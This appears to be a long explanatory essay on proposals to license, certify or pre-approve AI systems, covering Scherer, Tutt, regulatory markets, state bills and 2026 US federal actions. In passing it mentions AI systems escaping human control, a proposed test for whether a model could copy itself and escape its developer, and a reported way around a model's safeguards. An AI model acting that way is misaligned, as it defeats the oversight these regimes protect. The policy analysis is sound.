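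Scherer uses *discrete* to mean that developers assemble a system from parts that other people designed separately, often for other purposes. The delivery robot's navigation software, for example, might include an image-recognition library written without robots in mind. Finally, the system can be *opaque*. A car has about 30,000 parts, but parts makers and mechanics understand how they work together. An AI system may contain proprietary code that the company selling the system cannot inspect, so nobody further down the supply chain would notice a defect.

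These features make AI difficult to control in advance. A regulator may not know whom to regulate, and a firm that dislikes one country's rules can move its programmers to another. The same features make lawsuits after an injury harder. A court may think it unfair to blame either the developers of the image-recognition library or a delivery firm that could not inspect the software.

Danaher considered diffuseness and opacity the most serious of these problems. Regulating diffuse development would require countries to coordinate their rules, and he found their record on climate change and nuclear proliferation discouraging. He expected opacity to get worse as regulators began to use AI in their own decisions.

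### The prediction about large firms

Scherer thought regulation could still work. People could build AI in a dispersed and hidden way, but they would not necessarily do so, and investment suggested that large, visible companies would do much of the work. Google had bought DeepMind for $500 million in January 2014, one of more than a dozen AI and robotics companies it acquired in two years. IBM, Facebook and Microsoft also had large AI projects.

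Computing power was another reason to expect AI development to be concentrated. Scherer cited an estimate that the human brain performs about a billion billion operations a second. By the figures in his footnotes, that is about thirty times the speed of the fastest supercomputer of 2015 and about twenty million times that of a typical laptop. If advanced AI needed computing on that scale, governments and large corporations might be the only bodies able to build it "for many years", and regulators and courts can easily find such bodies.

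This prediction has held up well for the most capable systems. Recent laws and proposals rest on the assumption that a few large developers matter most. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis written for legislators, describes an Illinois bill, SB 315, that applies to developers of large models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The governor signed it in July 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The same analysis quotes Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, who wants mandatory testing for models above a threshold of computing power. However, Scherer did not foresee which companies would lead. Anthropic did not exist in 2016, and its rival OpenAI was a few months old.

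Diffuseness has turned out to be more of a problem in how people use AI than in how they build it. Hadfield and Clark (2023) point out in *Regulatory Markets* that making something new with an existing model takes little skill or money, so developers release tools that they cannot test for every use. A regulator can find the company that trained a model much more easily than the thousands of firms that adapt it.

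### Legislatures, agencies and courts

Scherer would have the legislature set the goals of regulation and delegate the rest. Legislatures have the best claim to decide how much risk the public should accept, and whether some tasks, such as those of soldiers and police officers, should always stay with humans. But legislators are generalists who depend heavily on lobbyists and brief hearings for technical advice, and they have little time to learn. After the 2012 elections, the Democratic campaign committee advised new members of the House to spend four or five hours a day on calls to donors and other outreach.

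Agencies can hire specialists, investigate on their own initiative and act before anyone is hurt. Scherer acknowledged that AI might erode these advantages. When a technology is new, the few people who understand it can earn far more in industry. The leading methods in AI had also changed repeatedly over sixty years, so experts on current systems might struggle to judge later ones. A legislature can design an agency however it likes, but the agency becomes much harder to change once the statute has passed. Writing a federal rule also takes so long that the product it covers may be obsolete by the time the rule applies.

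Courts are good at finding out what happened in one case. Lawyers can force a company to hand over its design documents and then question its engineers under oath. But the court considers only the product that failed. If an investment program makes one disastrous trade and many good ones, the jury will mostly hear about the disaster. Plaintiffs' lawyers also choose cases for the money they might recover, so they may sue over self-driving cars and overlook a more dangerous but less visible system. Each side can also find an expert to support it.

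Under Scherer's proposal, legislatures set goals, the agency judges whether systems are safe, and courts decide who pays when something goes wrong. The agency is the weakest part of his argument, since he gives it the most technical job and also explains why it may lack the staff to do it. But he argues that a panel of specialists who are slightly out of date will still usually judge a system's safety better than a jury listening to paid witnesses.

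### The Artificial Intelligence Development Act

Scherer's proposed statute, the Artificial Intelligence Development Act, would begin by stating its purpose, which would be to ensure that AI is "safe, secure, susceptible to human control, and aligned ...". The reference to control reflects Scherer's concern that a system's operators, or even all humans, might become unable to stop it.

The Act would create an independent agency with a policymaking board and a certification staff. The president would appoint the board's members and Congress would approve them. Both the board and the staff would need education or experience in AI, and the agency would adjust the mix of specialists as research changed.

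A developer would first test its system under the agency's rules, and tests that followed those rules would be exempt from strict liability. The rules would require a closed environment. Scherer suggests that they might forbid tests on networked computers, on robots, or on systems connected to equipment, such as a 3D printer, that would let them affect the physical world. He also suggests that they might exclude systems above a certain level of computing power. Later AI proposals include similar thresholds, but under Scherer's scheme an application for certification has to include results from approved tests, so a system too powerful for the test rules would have no obvious way to obtain a certificate.

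The developer would then apply for certification and would have to disclose the complete source code, the hardware and software used in testing, the test results, and anything else relevant to safety. The agency would learn less from source code now than Scherer expected. Hadfield and Clark explain that in modern machine learning, people write the training procedure but the machine produces the model, which may have billions of numerical parameters that are hard to interpret. The agency would therefore have to rely more on its own tests, which the Act also provides for.

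The agency's staff would judge applications against published standards, which Scherer suggests might cover the risk of physical harm, the alignment of the system's goals and the means of keeping it under human control. A certificate could be limited to certain settings or depend on certain precautions, so the agency might approve the delivery robot for pavements but not for hospital corridors. New versions of a certified system would go through a quicker review, as generic copies of approved drugs do.

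If a certified system injured someone, the victim would have to show that a defendant had been negligent in designing, making or operating it. If a suit over a certified system's design succeeded, the agency would publish a report on the failure, much as the National Transportation Safety Board does after an air crash. For an uncertified system, liability would be strict, and joint and several among all the companies that developed, distributed, sold or operated it. Scherer avoided Vladeck's similar idea of treating the companies as a "common enterprise" because the designers of separate components may have no relationship.

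If every company responsible for a certified system were insolvent, a victim who had won in court could claim the unpaid amount from a fund that the agency would run. The fund's money would come from the agency's fees or from Congress.

Protection would end where someone modified the system. A manufacturer could lose protection if it sold to a distributor without a licence agreement forbidding changes. The judge would hold a pretrial hearing to determine whether the system still matched a certified version and, if not, when it stopped matching. Defendants responsible for the system before that point would face only negligence claims, and those responsible afterwards would be strictly liable. This rule would be much harder to apply to a system that keeps learning, because it changes without anyone modifying it. Scherer does not say whether a delivery robot that has learned new routes would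 still count as certified.

The Act would normally exempt products already on sale a year before it passed, but the agency could set up a separate review for any that seemed dangerous.

### What a certificate would be worth

An example with invented figures shows how the incentive works. Suppose a firm's system has a 1% chance of causing $10 million of harm, and a victim who had to prove negligence would succeed 30% of the time. Without a certificate, the firm pays for any harm the system causes, so its expected liability is 1% of $10 million, or $100,000. With a certificate, it pays only if the victim proves negligence, so its expected liability falls to $30,000. A firm that cares only about money will therefore apply if certification, including any changes the agency demands, costs less than the $70,000 it saves.

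Certification may reduce the other $70,000 of expected harm by making the accident less likely, but if the accident still happens and nobody was careless, the victim bears the loss. Scherer worried that learning machines would do things their makers could not foresee and leave victims with no one to sue. His Act closes that gap only for uncertified systems. A certificate might even widen the gap, since a defendant could cite the agency's approval as evidence of care.

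Now suppose the possible harm is $10 billion, still with a 1% chance, and the firm has assets of $50 million. Because the firm can lose at most $50 million, its expected liability is $500,000 without a certificate and $150,000 with one, so the certificate is worth only $350,000. If the firm could pay in full, the certificate would be worth $70 million. The potential harm is a thousand times as large as in the first example, but the incentive to seek certification is only five times as large. The certificate's value would stay at $350,000 even if the harm were $100 billion.

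Joint and several liability helps somewhat, because it makes the assets of everyone in the chain available to pay damages. A large retailer or cloud company would hesitate to handle an uncertified system that could cost it billions. But some harms are too large for any group of companies to pay for, and the threat of a lawsuit is too weak to deter them, however strict the rule is.

The compensation fund would pay victims whom the company could not, but it would not fix this problem, because the company would still lose no more than its $50 million. The fund would also pay only people who had proved negligence over a certified system, so victims of a bankrupt company that had never applied would get nothing from it. The agency could not easily finance the fund from fees either. In the second example, the fund's expected payout for this one system would be nearly $30 million. If the agency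 charged the company that amount, the company would do better to skip certification, because being certified saves it only $350,000. The money would have to come mostly from other applicants or from taxpayers.

Scherer's fallback was an agency modelled on the FDA, which requires several phases of testing before it approves a drug. He wrote that such an approach might be necessary if AI "truly poses a catastrophic risk". It would restore a firm's incentive to make its product safe, because a firm that cannot sell its product loses its revenue however few assets it has. It would not prevent harm before sale, during training or inside the developer's offices, unless the agency also controlled testing. Scherer also mentioned compulsory insurance. Insurers would charge more for riskier systems, but they too have limits on what they can pay.

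In June 2026 Amodei called for something close to the fallback. The analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes his proposal to model AI regulation on the FAA, giving the regulator power to block or reverse the release of the most advanced models if they fail safety tests. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Scherer had not wanted an agency to have this power because he thought it would stifle innovation.

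### Danaher on certifying unpredictable systems

In his second post for IEET, Danaher called the proposal clever but argued that it neglected two of the problems Scherer had described. One was finding somebody to regulate. Joint and several liability gives everyone in a supply chain a reason to want certification, but only if they are making something to sell. A loose network of programmers in several countries might have no product and no company. Scherer's prediction about large firms answers much of this objection for the most powerful systems, but not for people who modify a model and give it away.

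Danaher's other objection is harder to answer. If AI systems do things that their designers cannot anticipate, the agency's staff will not be able to anticipate them either, so it is unclear what a certificate of safety would mean. Strict liability can deal with unforeseen behavior because it applies afterward, but under Scherer's Act a certificate issued beforehand replaces strict liability with a weaker rule.

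The agency could partly address this problem by limiting a certificate to conditions it had tested, and by checking for safeguards, such as a reliable way to switch the system off, that are useful even when nobody knows what will go wrong. Aviation and drug regulators also approve products that later have problems they did not foresee. But this approach works best for moderate harms, where a mistaken certificate leads to a few injuries and a published report. Danaher thought the scheme would probably be better than nothing, but that anyone who believed AI threatened humanity's existence was unlikely to see much value in it.

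### Private regulators in place of an agency

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar then at the University of Toronto, and Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic, tried to solve the staffing problem that Scherer had identified. They argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to regulate AI, and that industry bodies that write their own standards do not answer to voters.

In their "regulatory markets", the government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a reasonably low accident rate for autonomous vehicles. It then licenses private regulators that can show they achieve those outcomes. Companies have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, and the regulators compete for their business. A private regulator could pay engineers industry salaries and invest in new tools, such as software that continuously samples a bank's transactions and checks how its AI is performing. The same firm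 could hold licences in many countries, which would ease the problem of diffuse development without a treaty.

Regulatory markets differ from Scherer's scheme because companies have to take part, so the incentive does not depend on how much a firm could lose in court. Private regulators competing for customers may become too lenient. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by checking results and setting rules for the private regulators. Officials must therefore be able to tell whether an outcome has been achieved, which is difficult when the goal is to prevent a catastrophe that has not yet happened. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that regulatory markets will not suit every circumstance.

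### SB 813 and the shrinking legal shield

California's SB 813 at first combined private certifiers with a reward like Scherer's, protection from liability. Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025 with the backing of Fathom, a nonprofit that hoped to become one of the certifiers. Under the March 2025 version, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the state's attorney general would designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations". Nobody would be liable for personal injury or property damage caused by an AI system that one of these organizations had certified, except for intentional misconduct.

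This protected companies much more than Scherer's proposal, which left them liable for negligence. The committee gave the example of a company that installs certified self-driving software in its fleet, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars out anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer. The committee argued that companies would have a reason not to look for dangers in a certified system, and that certifiers competing for business would lower their standards. The certifiers would also audit their own independence from the industry.

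Another difference was that Scherer would have made the law harsher for uncertified systems, whereas SB 813 left it unchanged for them and made it more lenient for certified ones. With the figures from the first example, and ignoring product liability, an uncertified firm would face the ordinary $30,000 and a certified firm almost nothing. The certificate would be worth less than half as much as under Scherer's Act, and victims would lose claims that they already had.

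Trial lawyers and consumer groups opposed the bill, as did the California Chamber of Commerce and the industry group TechNet, which objected to vague criteria and to industry's small role. In April 2025, McNerney agreed to replace the immunity with a rebuttable presumption of due care, under which a court would assume that a certified developer had been careful until the victim produced evidence to the contrary. The bill still did not get out of committee that May, according to BillTrack50. In October, Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom planned a new version with a different type of legal protection.

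The version of the bill that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026 requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", private auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers don't have to hire an auditor, and auditors may not accept payment that depends on their findings. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit's compliance with the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the scheme as a "voluntary flexible framework" that takes effect on January 1.

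The Consumer Attorneys of California argued in 2025 that courts could already consider whether a company had followed good safety standards, so the law gives developers little that is new. If an audit reduced the victim's chance of proving negligence from 30% to 25%, it would save the firm in the first example $5,000. Developers may still want audits to reassure customers or insurers, but the threat of liability gives them much less reason to get them than Scherer intended.

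Other states chose different amounts of protection. Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, as introduced, offers the most. It would presume that the maker of a verified system was not liable, and a victim could overcome the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence of specified misconduct, such as recklessness or misleading the verifier, which does not include ordinary carelessness. But the presumption would cover only the risks that the verifier was licensed to assess, and a company could lose it by failing to report newly discovered dangers. That partly answers the complaint that a certified company has no reason to keep looking for problems.

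In May 2026, Connecticut's legislature passed a pilot programme that lets the state's consumer protection department approve up to five verifiers (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). Companies that pass verification will receive "evidentiary support" in lawsuits, according to a press release from Fathom, in which Hadfield praised the programme as a working version of independent verification. Virginia ordered only a study, and the Virginia General Assembly's *CHAPTER 426* gave a commission until November 1, 2026 to recommend whether to create such a scheme and, if so, whether the state could license the verifiers.

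Scherer had expected state laws to achieve little, because researchers could move. Moving would protect them less from liability than from controls on research, since a state's courts can generally hear a claim over an injury that happened there, wherever the developer wrote the code. But a developer that sells across the country would face a different bargain in each state.

Elsewhere, legislators have stopped offering legal protection in return for cooperation and have begun to require audits. The Illinois law makes large developers hire an independent auditor every year. Under a draft federal bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, a national centre would license verification organizations, and large developers would have to retain one to check their compliance twice a year. Both are closer to Hadfield and Clark's compulsory market than to Scherer's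 voluntary certificate, because a developer would have to pay for the audit even if it did not fear being sued.

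## Tutt's agency to approve algorithms before sale

Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) proposed a federal agency that could stop the sale of complex and dangerous algorithms. An auditor hired under the Illinois law can criticise an AI system but cannot stop its sale. Under Tutt's proposal, a company would have to show the agency that its algorithm was safe and effective for its intended use, and that the company had taken satisfactory measures against misuse. Tutt, then a Justice Department lawyer writing in a personal capacity, modelled the agency on the FDA, which Scherer had treated only as a fallback.

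### Why learning algorithms

Tutt credits Calo's white paper as an influence but agrees with Balkin on what to regulate. He argues that a change in algorithms created the need for new rules, so an agency should regulate algorithms whether or not they control a robot.

Programmers had begun to train software instead of specifying everything it did. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, judged positions using about 8,000 features, most of which its programmers had weighted by hand. Tutt compares Deep Blue to a Swiss watch. A spam filter, by contrast, uses emails that people have marked as junk to calculate how much each word should count. More advanced programs also determine which features matter. Giraffe, a chess program from 2015, learned to judge positions by playing against itself for 72 hours.

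Tutt expected such programs to cause problems because it can be hard to predict what an algorithm will do in a new situation, and hard to explain afterwards why it did what it did.

Tutt's example of a baffling mistake comes from Watson, the IBM system that beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. In the category "U.S. Cities", a clue asked for the city whose largest airport is named after a Second World War hero and whose second largest is named after a battle. Both humans answered Chicago, but Watson answered Toronto. Its engineers could only suggest possible reasons, such as that Watson had learned that category names are a weak guide to the answer, that some American towns are called Toronto, and that the Canadian city has a team in baseball's American League. They had no ready-made way to teach Watson to avoid the mistake in future.

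The other example is a fatal crash in 2016 in which Tesla's Autopilot system did not brake when a lorry turned left in front of the car. The radar and cameras might have missed the trailer, or the software might have failed to distinguish its white side from a bright sky. The software might also have mistaken the trailer for an overhead sign, or detected the danger too late to stop. Each of these faults would need a different repair, and Tutt concedes that the algorithm may not have failed at all.

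Both cases are better evidence that failures are hard to explain than that testing cannot find them. Watson also assigned its answer very low confidence. A regulator could use such ratings even if nobody understood the system's reasoning, for instance by requiring a medical program to refer uncertain cases to a doctor.

Lawsuits depend more heavily on explaining why an algorithm caused harm. If a program for screening job applicants rejects too many women, the cause might be a programming error, training data that reflects past discrimination, or chance. Responsibility could also fall on a company that sold only the training data, or on an employee who approved the program's choices. Tutt thought courts would take too long to resolve these questions, especially where an algorithm caused many small harms or a rare disaster.

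### The comparison with drugs

Drug companies also sell products that they do not fully understand. When they begin developing a drug, Tutt writes, their theories about why it might work are little better than smart guesses, and the body's chemistry makes side effects hard to predict. Pfizer was developing Viagra for heart disease when it discovered that the drug treats erectile dysfunction. The FDA therefore requires trials. An agency could similarly approve an algorithm that performed well enough in controlled tests, even if nobody could fully explain it.

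Tutt uses the FDA's history to argue for creating his proposed agency before a disaster. A 1906 law set rules on drug purity and labelling, but companies could still sell most drugs without testing them. In 1937 a Tennessee manufacturer wanted to make sulfanilamide, a foul-tasting antibacterial drug, easier for children to take. It mixed the drug with diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting chemical used as antifreeze, and did not check whether the mixture was toxic. More than a hundred people died, many of them children, before the FDA could find and destroy the remaining bottles. The following year, Congress gave the FDA power to review new drugs before sale.

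These deaths are a good argument for compulsory testing, but they have little to do with mysterious products. The FDA already knew that diethylene glycol was poisonous, and a simple animal test would have revealed the danger.

Thalidomide is a closer parallel. An American company applied to sell the sedative in 1960, and the FDA delayed approval because the company's claims did not match even basic animal results. During the delay, evidence emerged that the drug caused severe birth defects. It harmed thousands of children worldwide, but only a handful in the United States, where the company had distributed it for supposed experiments. Congress then tightened the rules for drug trials. But the delay helped partly because people in other countries were already taking the drug. A company can release software everywhere on the same day, so a cautious regulator might have no foreign experience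 to learn from.

### What the agency would do

Tutt describes three roles for the agency, and it could use different ones for different algorithms. As a standard-setter, it would begin by classifying them, so that most would escape federal scrutiny. He offers this possible scale:

| Type | Nickname | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White box | Follows fixed instructions and is entirely deterministic |
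| 1 | Grey box | Not deterministic, but easy to predict and explain |
| 2 | Black box | Emergent behaviour makes it difficult or impossible to predict or explain |
| 3 | Sentient | Can pass a Turing test, or has reached or exceeded human intelligence |
| 4 | Singularity | Can improve itself recursively |

The scale is a poor guide to danger. A film recommendation program may be a black box but do little damage, while the throttle software in the Toyota case was conventional code. Tutt says elsewhere that the agency should also consider potential for harm, but the table omits it. The last two types describe ability rather than how hard a system is to understand. A chatbot that passed a Turing test, by convincing people in conversation that it was human, could count as "sentient" whether or not it felt anything. Tutt thought Type 4 was probably a long way off.

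The agency could also set performance standards. A trading program would have to predict the volatility of its returns with 95% confidence, and its owner would have to report that volatility to investors. A program for screening job applicants could not underrepresent any protected group by more than 20%, a figure based on existing federal guidelines. Other standards might encourage explainable designs or divide liability among programmers, distributors and users.

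As a light regulator, the agency would require disclosure. At the mildest level, an outside organisation could certify the code or training data and keep them secret. A company might instead have to publish a plain description of how well its algorithm worked and what mistakes it was likely to make. In serious cases, the agency could order the company to reveal technical details despite state laws protecting trade secrets.

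The agency would require approval before sale only when acting as a gatekeeper. It could attach conditions, such as allowing a cruise-control algorithm only on highways. Selling an unapproved algorithm, or using an approved one for an unapproved purpose, could lead to legal penalties. The restriction on use is stricter than American drug law, which generally lets doctors prescribe an approved drug for other conditions. It would also be hard to apply to a general-purpose chatbot, because the developer cannot list everything people will use it for.

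### States and existing agencies

Tutt thinks state regulation would be too slow and inconsistent for software that crosses borders, although state courts adapted to the car and each state can try its own approach. He acknowledges that federal agencies can pursue a narrow mission regardless of the side effects, let news coverage set their priorities, or treat similar risks differently. His remedy is an agency with more expertise and more protection from politics.

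He also rejects leaving cars to NHTSA, drones to the FAA and so on. Like Calo, he fears that separate agencies would not share what they learned, and that the same learning algorithm might one day drive a car and fly an aeroplane under different rules. Tutt borrows from Oren Bar-Gill and Elizabeth Warren, who made the case for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). They argued that banking regulators had little interest in using their power to protect borrowers, while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was interested but lacked the authority.

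The parallel is imperfect, since NHTSA does want to prevent crashes. The Toyota investigation showed that it lacked expertise, which Calo's commission could have supplied without taking over NHTSA's powers. The case for a new regulator is stronger for systems that no safety agency covers, such as a chatbot that can help someone break into a computer network.

Tutt expected companies to accept federal regulation partly because it could replace conflicting state rules and limit lawsuits. But such limits might leave someone injured by an approved algorithm's unforeseen behaviour without compensation, in which case Danaher's objection to Scherer's certificates would also apply to Tutt's proposal.

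### How many miles would prove a car safe?

Tutt's sample standard for approving a self-driving car would require 95% confidence that the car will be involved in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. There would also have to be fewer than 80 injuries over the same distance. He based these figures on American road deaths and injuries in 2012.

Suppose a car just fails to meet the safety standard, with a true rate of 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. If *r* is its rate per mile, its chance of driving *n* miles without a fatal accident is approximately e^(−*rn*). For 95% confidence that a clean record isn't luck, this chance must be no more than 5%, which requires *rn* to be at least about 3. Dividing 3 by 0.0000000113 gives about 265 million miles.

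That distance assumes the car has no fatal accidents. With one, it would need to drive about 420 million miles, and with two, about 557 million. Even a car twice as safe as the standard requires has only a 22% chance of driving 265 million miles without a fatal accident.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study from the research organisation RAND, had reached a similar result. It calculated that, for a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a car would need to drive 275 million miles without a failure, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, Paddock told GlobalSpec. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take twelve years to complete Tutt's test. Demonstrating a 20% improvement over human drivers can take far more driving. *Automated Driving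 System Safety* (2020) cites a RAND figure of 5 billion miles.

Software updates make the problem worse. If an update changes how the car drives, the miles driven before it are not direct evidence about the new version, and a strict regulator would start counting again.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not prove a car safe before release. They recommended developing other methods, such as simulation and pilot studies, and regulations that could adapt as evidence came in. In a mailing-list discussion titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one researcher argued that their calculation was unrealistic because it ignored everything known about a car except its mileage. Developers take many precautions before a car reaches the road, and test miles add to the confidence they already have. An agency could therefore approve a car after far fewer miles, but it would rely on expert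 judgement about engineering and simulations rather than the statistical proof in Tutt's table.

The regulator could also look at injuries, which are about seventy times as common as fatal accidents by Tutt's figures. A car that injured no one could meet the injury part of the standard in less than 4 million miles. The regulator would then have to assume that a car that rarely injures people also rarely kills them.

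In September 2026, Waymo (2026), which operates driverless taxis, reported 270 million autonomous miles, just over Tutt's minimum. This does not establish that its cars meet his standard, because any fatal accident they were involved in, whoever caused it, would raise the required distance. Over the first 220 million miles, Waymo reported 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers had in the same areas. But it collected this evidence by operating on public roads, so the service could not have produced statistical proof about deaths if regulators had required that proof before allowing it to operate commercially.

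Tutt's agency would probably have had to approve cars in stages, starting with a small fleet in a few places and allowing more as the results came in. Staged approval works only if companies complete the later studies. Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, cites research on drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out further studies.

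### Innovation, capture and fit

Free-market critics worried most about delay. In the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*, Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson called licensing a recipe for "technological stagnation". They argued that developers update AI systems weekly or even daily, so an assessment could be out of date before it was finished. They also argued that judging AI in policing takes different policy expertise from judging it in music, that existing agencies have this expertise, and that an agency covering every use of AI would become a "shadow legislator".

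Tutt replied that the agency would leave most algorithms alone and could work alongside existing regulators. This answers the complaint about music software, but not the one about updates. The agency could approve limits within which a developer might change a product and review only changes that went beyond them, but it would still have to decide when a changed system had become a new one. Tutt also expected critics to say that it was too early to regulate, but he thought the interval between "too soon" and "too late" might be very short.

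Thierer and Chilson also feared regulatory capture, in which the agency would come to serve the companies it regulated. Established firms could help write rules that new competitors could not afford to follow. The AI Now Institute shares that fear, though it is much more favourable to regulation. It likes the idea of requiring companies to vet their systems before release, but warns that "check-box certification" could distract from enforcing existing laws.

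Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, defines approval as a process in which a regulator makes a company run experiments and then uses the results to decide whether the company may sell its product. A licence that requires only a fee and a form does not qualify. Drug companies have a reason to behave well, because they will need the same regulator to approve their future products.

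Carpenter doubts that this system would transfer easily to the most advanced AI. The FDA can identify the molecule it is regulating and the company responsible for it. It knows about most of the experiments, and doctors have spent decades learning to recognise and count harms such as liver damage. But small changes can turn one AI model into thousands of variants, and a business that adapts a model may have had no part in building it. Regulators may also face dangers that nobody has imagined, let alone assigned a probability. A failed drug usually goes unused, but someone might steal and use a model that failed its tests.

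Carpenter considers some of these problems manageable. Like Scherer, he thinks high costs may concentrate the work in a few large companies, whose projects regulators could detect by their use of computing power or energy. Standard tests could make models easier to compare. He also suggests war games and fiction to help regulators think about harms that have never happened, though he warns against banning a product merely because someone can imagine a disaster.

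Alicia Solow-Niederman, in *Administering Artificial Intelligence* (2020), argued that creating an agency would not by itself overcome the private sector's advantage in expertise and money. Tutt thought one agency could attract better people than ten agencies or fifty states could. That may be true, but a single agency would still face the staffing problem that Scherer identified.

### Presidential control

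Tutt also wanted to protect his agency from political pressure. He admired the design of the CFPB, which had a single director whom the president could dismiss only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. A federal appeals court had just ruled this arrangement unconstitutional, so Tutt suggested in a footnote that his agency might need several commissioners instead.

The full appeals court later upheld the CFPB's design, but the Supreme Court struck down the director's protection from dismissal in *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020). Axios' *The Supreme Court case that could hand Trump unchecked power* notes that the justices ruled against another single-director agency in 2021. An independent commission remained possible until June 29, 2026, when the Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can dismiss FTC members at will. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*,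 the 1935 case that had let Congress protect them.

Tutt's agency would almost certainly fall under the new rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court treats making binding rules, deciding cases and suing companies as executive power, which the president must control. On the same day, the Court upheld removal protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the Fed's distinct history, which a new AI regulator would lack.

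Congress could still require Senate confirmation of the commissioners, or a supermajority vote that needed at least one member of the minority party. Such rules would slow the agency down, and a president could dismiss commissioners who refused to cooperate. The FDA never had the independence Tutt wanted, since the president can dismiss its commissioner at will. His case for specialist testing therefore still holds after the decision, but he can no longer answer fears of political interference by pointing to the agency's structure.

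### From Altman's proposal to the 2026 framework

The licensing idea attracted wide attention in May 2023, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified to a Senate subcommittee. In the testimony, which the AI Now Institute reprints, he proposed an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could withdraw the licence. Models would have to pass safety tests before release, including one for whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's control. Independent experts would also audit the models. Tutt had wanted an agency to approve algorithms for particular uses, such as driving, while Altman wanted to license the development of powerful models whatever their use. Researchers concerned with catastrophic risk soon published their own licensing proposals.

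Congress did not create the agency. President Biden issued an executive order in October 2023 requiring leading AI companies to share safety test results with the government. President Trump rescinded it within hours of returning to office in January 2025 (Loesel 2026).

That change followed Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. In May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to become a "gatekeeper" for the most powerful models. The order Trump signed on June 2, published as Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), was more modest. Under it, the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking abilities to decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then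 give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Lawfare reported that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days.

By its own terms, the order's section on these models does not authorise a mandatory licence or approval. As Just Security points out, the president could not have imposed such a requirement without authority from Congress. As a result, developers could decline to take part or the review could be too short to find the risks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

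Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, forcing the company to withdraw them from public use. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised the decision as arbitrary. The decision apparently followed a report from Amazon of a way around the model's safeguards, and the government had not used a formal test or an agreed threshold. Anthropic restored access on July 1.

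OpenAI had planned an open release of GPT-5.6, but on June 26 it released the model only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. The administration cleared a wider launch in July, according to reporting quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials were deciding which organisations got early access. In the same report, a White House official denied giving approvals for private companies' releases.

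Adam Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published in Lawfare, and argues that the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, reached the same conclusion about licensing in June. The label fits the largest companies reasonably well, since they have seen what can happen to a model without the government's consent. It doesn't fit the whole industry, because the framework completed in August exempts American models that anyone can download, according to Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*.

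The government thus gained some of the gatekeeping power that Tutt had proposed, but without the law, the expert agency or the published standards. The tests are classified. They mainly concern hacking, so a model could pass them and still give dangerous medical advice. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser quoted by PYMNTS, called it an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" and said that officials had not hired the experts they needed. Conner wants Congress to let the executive restrict a dangerous model temporarily, with public disclosure and a right to challenge the decision in court. Developers may also object on constitutional grounds. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, count as protected speech, but he recommends building free-speech safeguards into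 any licensing system.

### State laws without a veto

California, New York and Illinois have chosen weaker rules but put them in statutes that anyone can read. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require safety frameworks, as well as incident reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will add a requirement for annual independent audits in 2028. None of these laws requires developers to get state approval before releasing a model.

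They could still help prepare for an approval system. Carpenter suggests starting with registration and reporting, which would show regulators how much useful evidence companies provide and what kinds of harm occur. Incident reports from several states might eventually give AI regulators something like the lists of side effects that drug regulators use.

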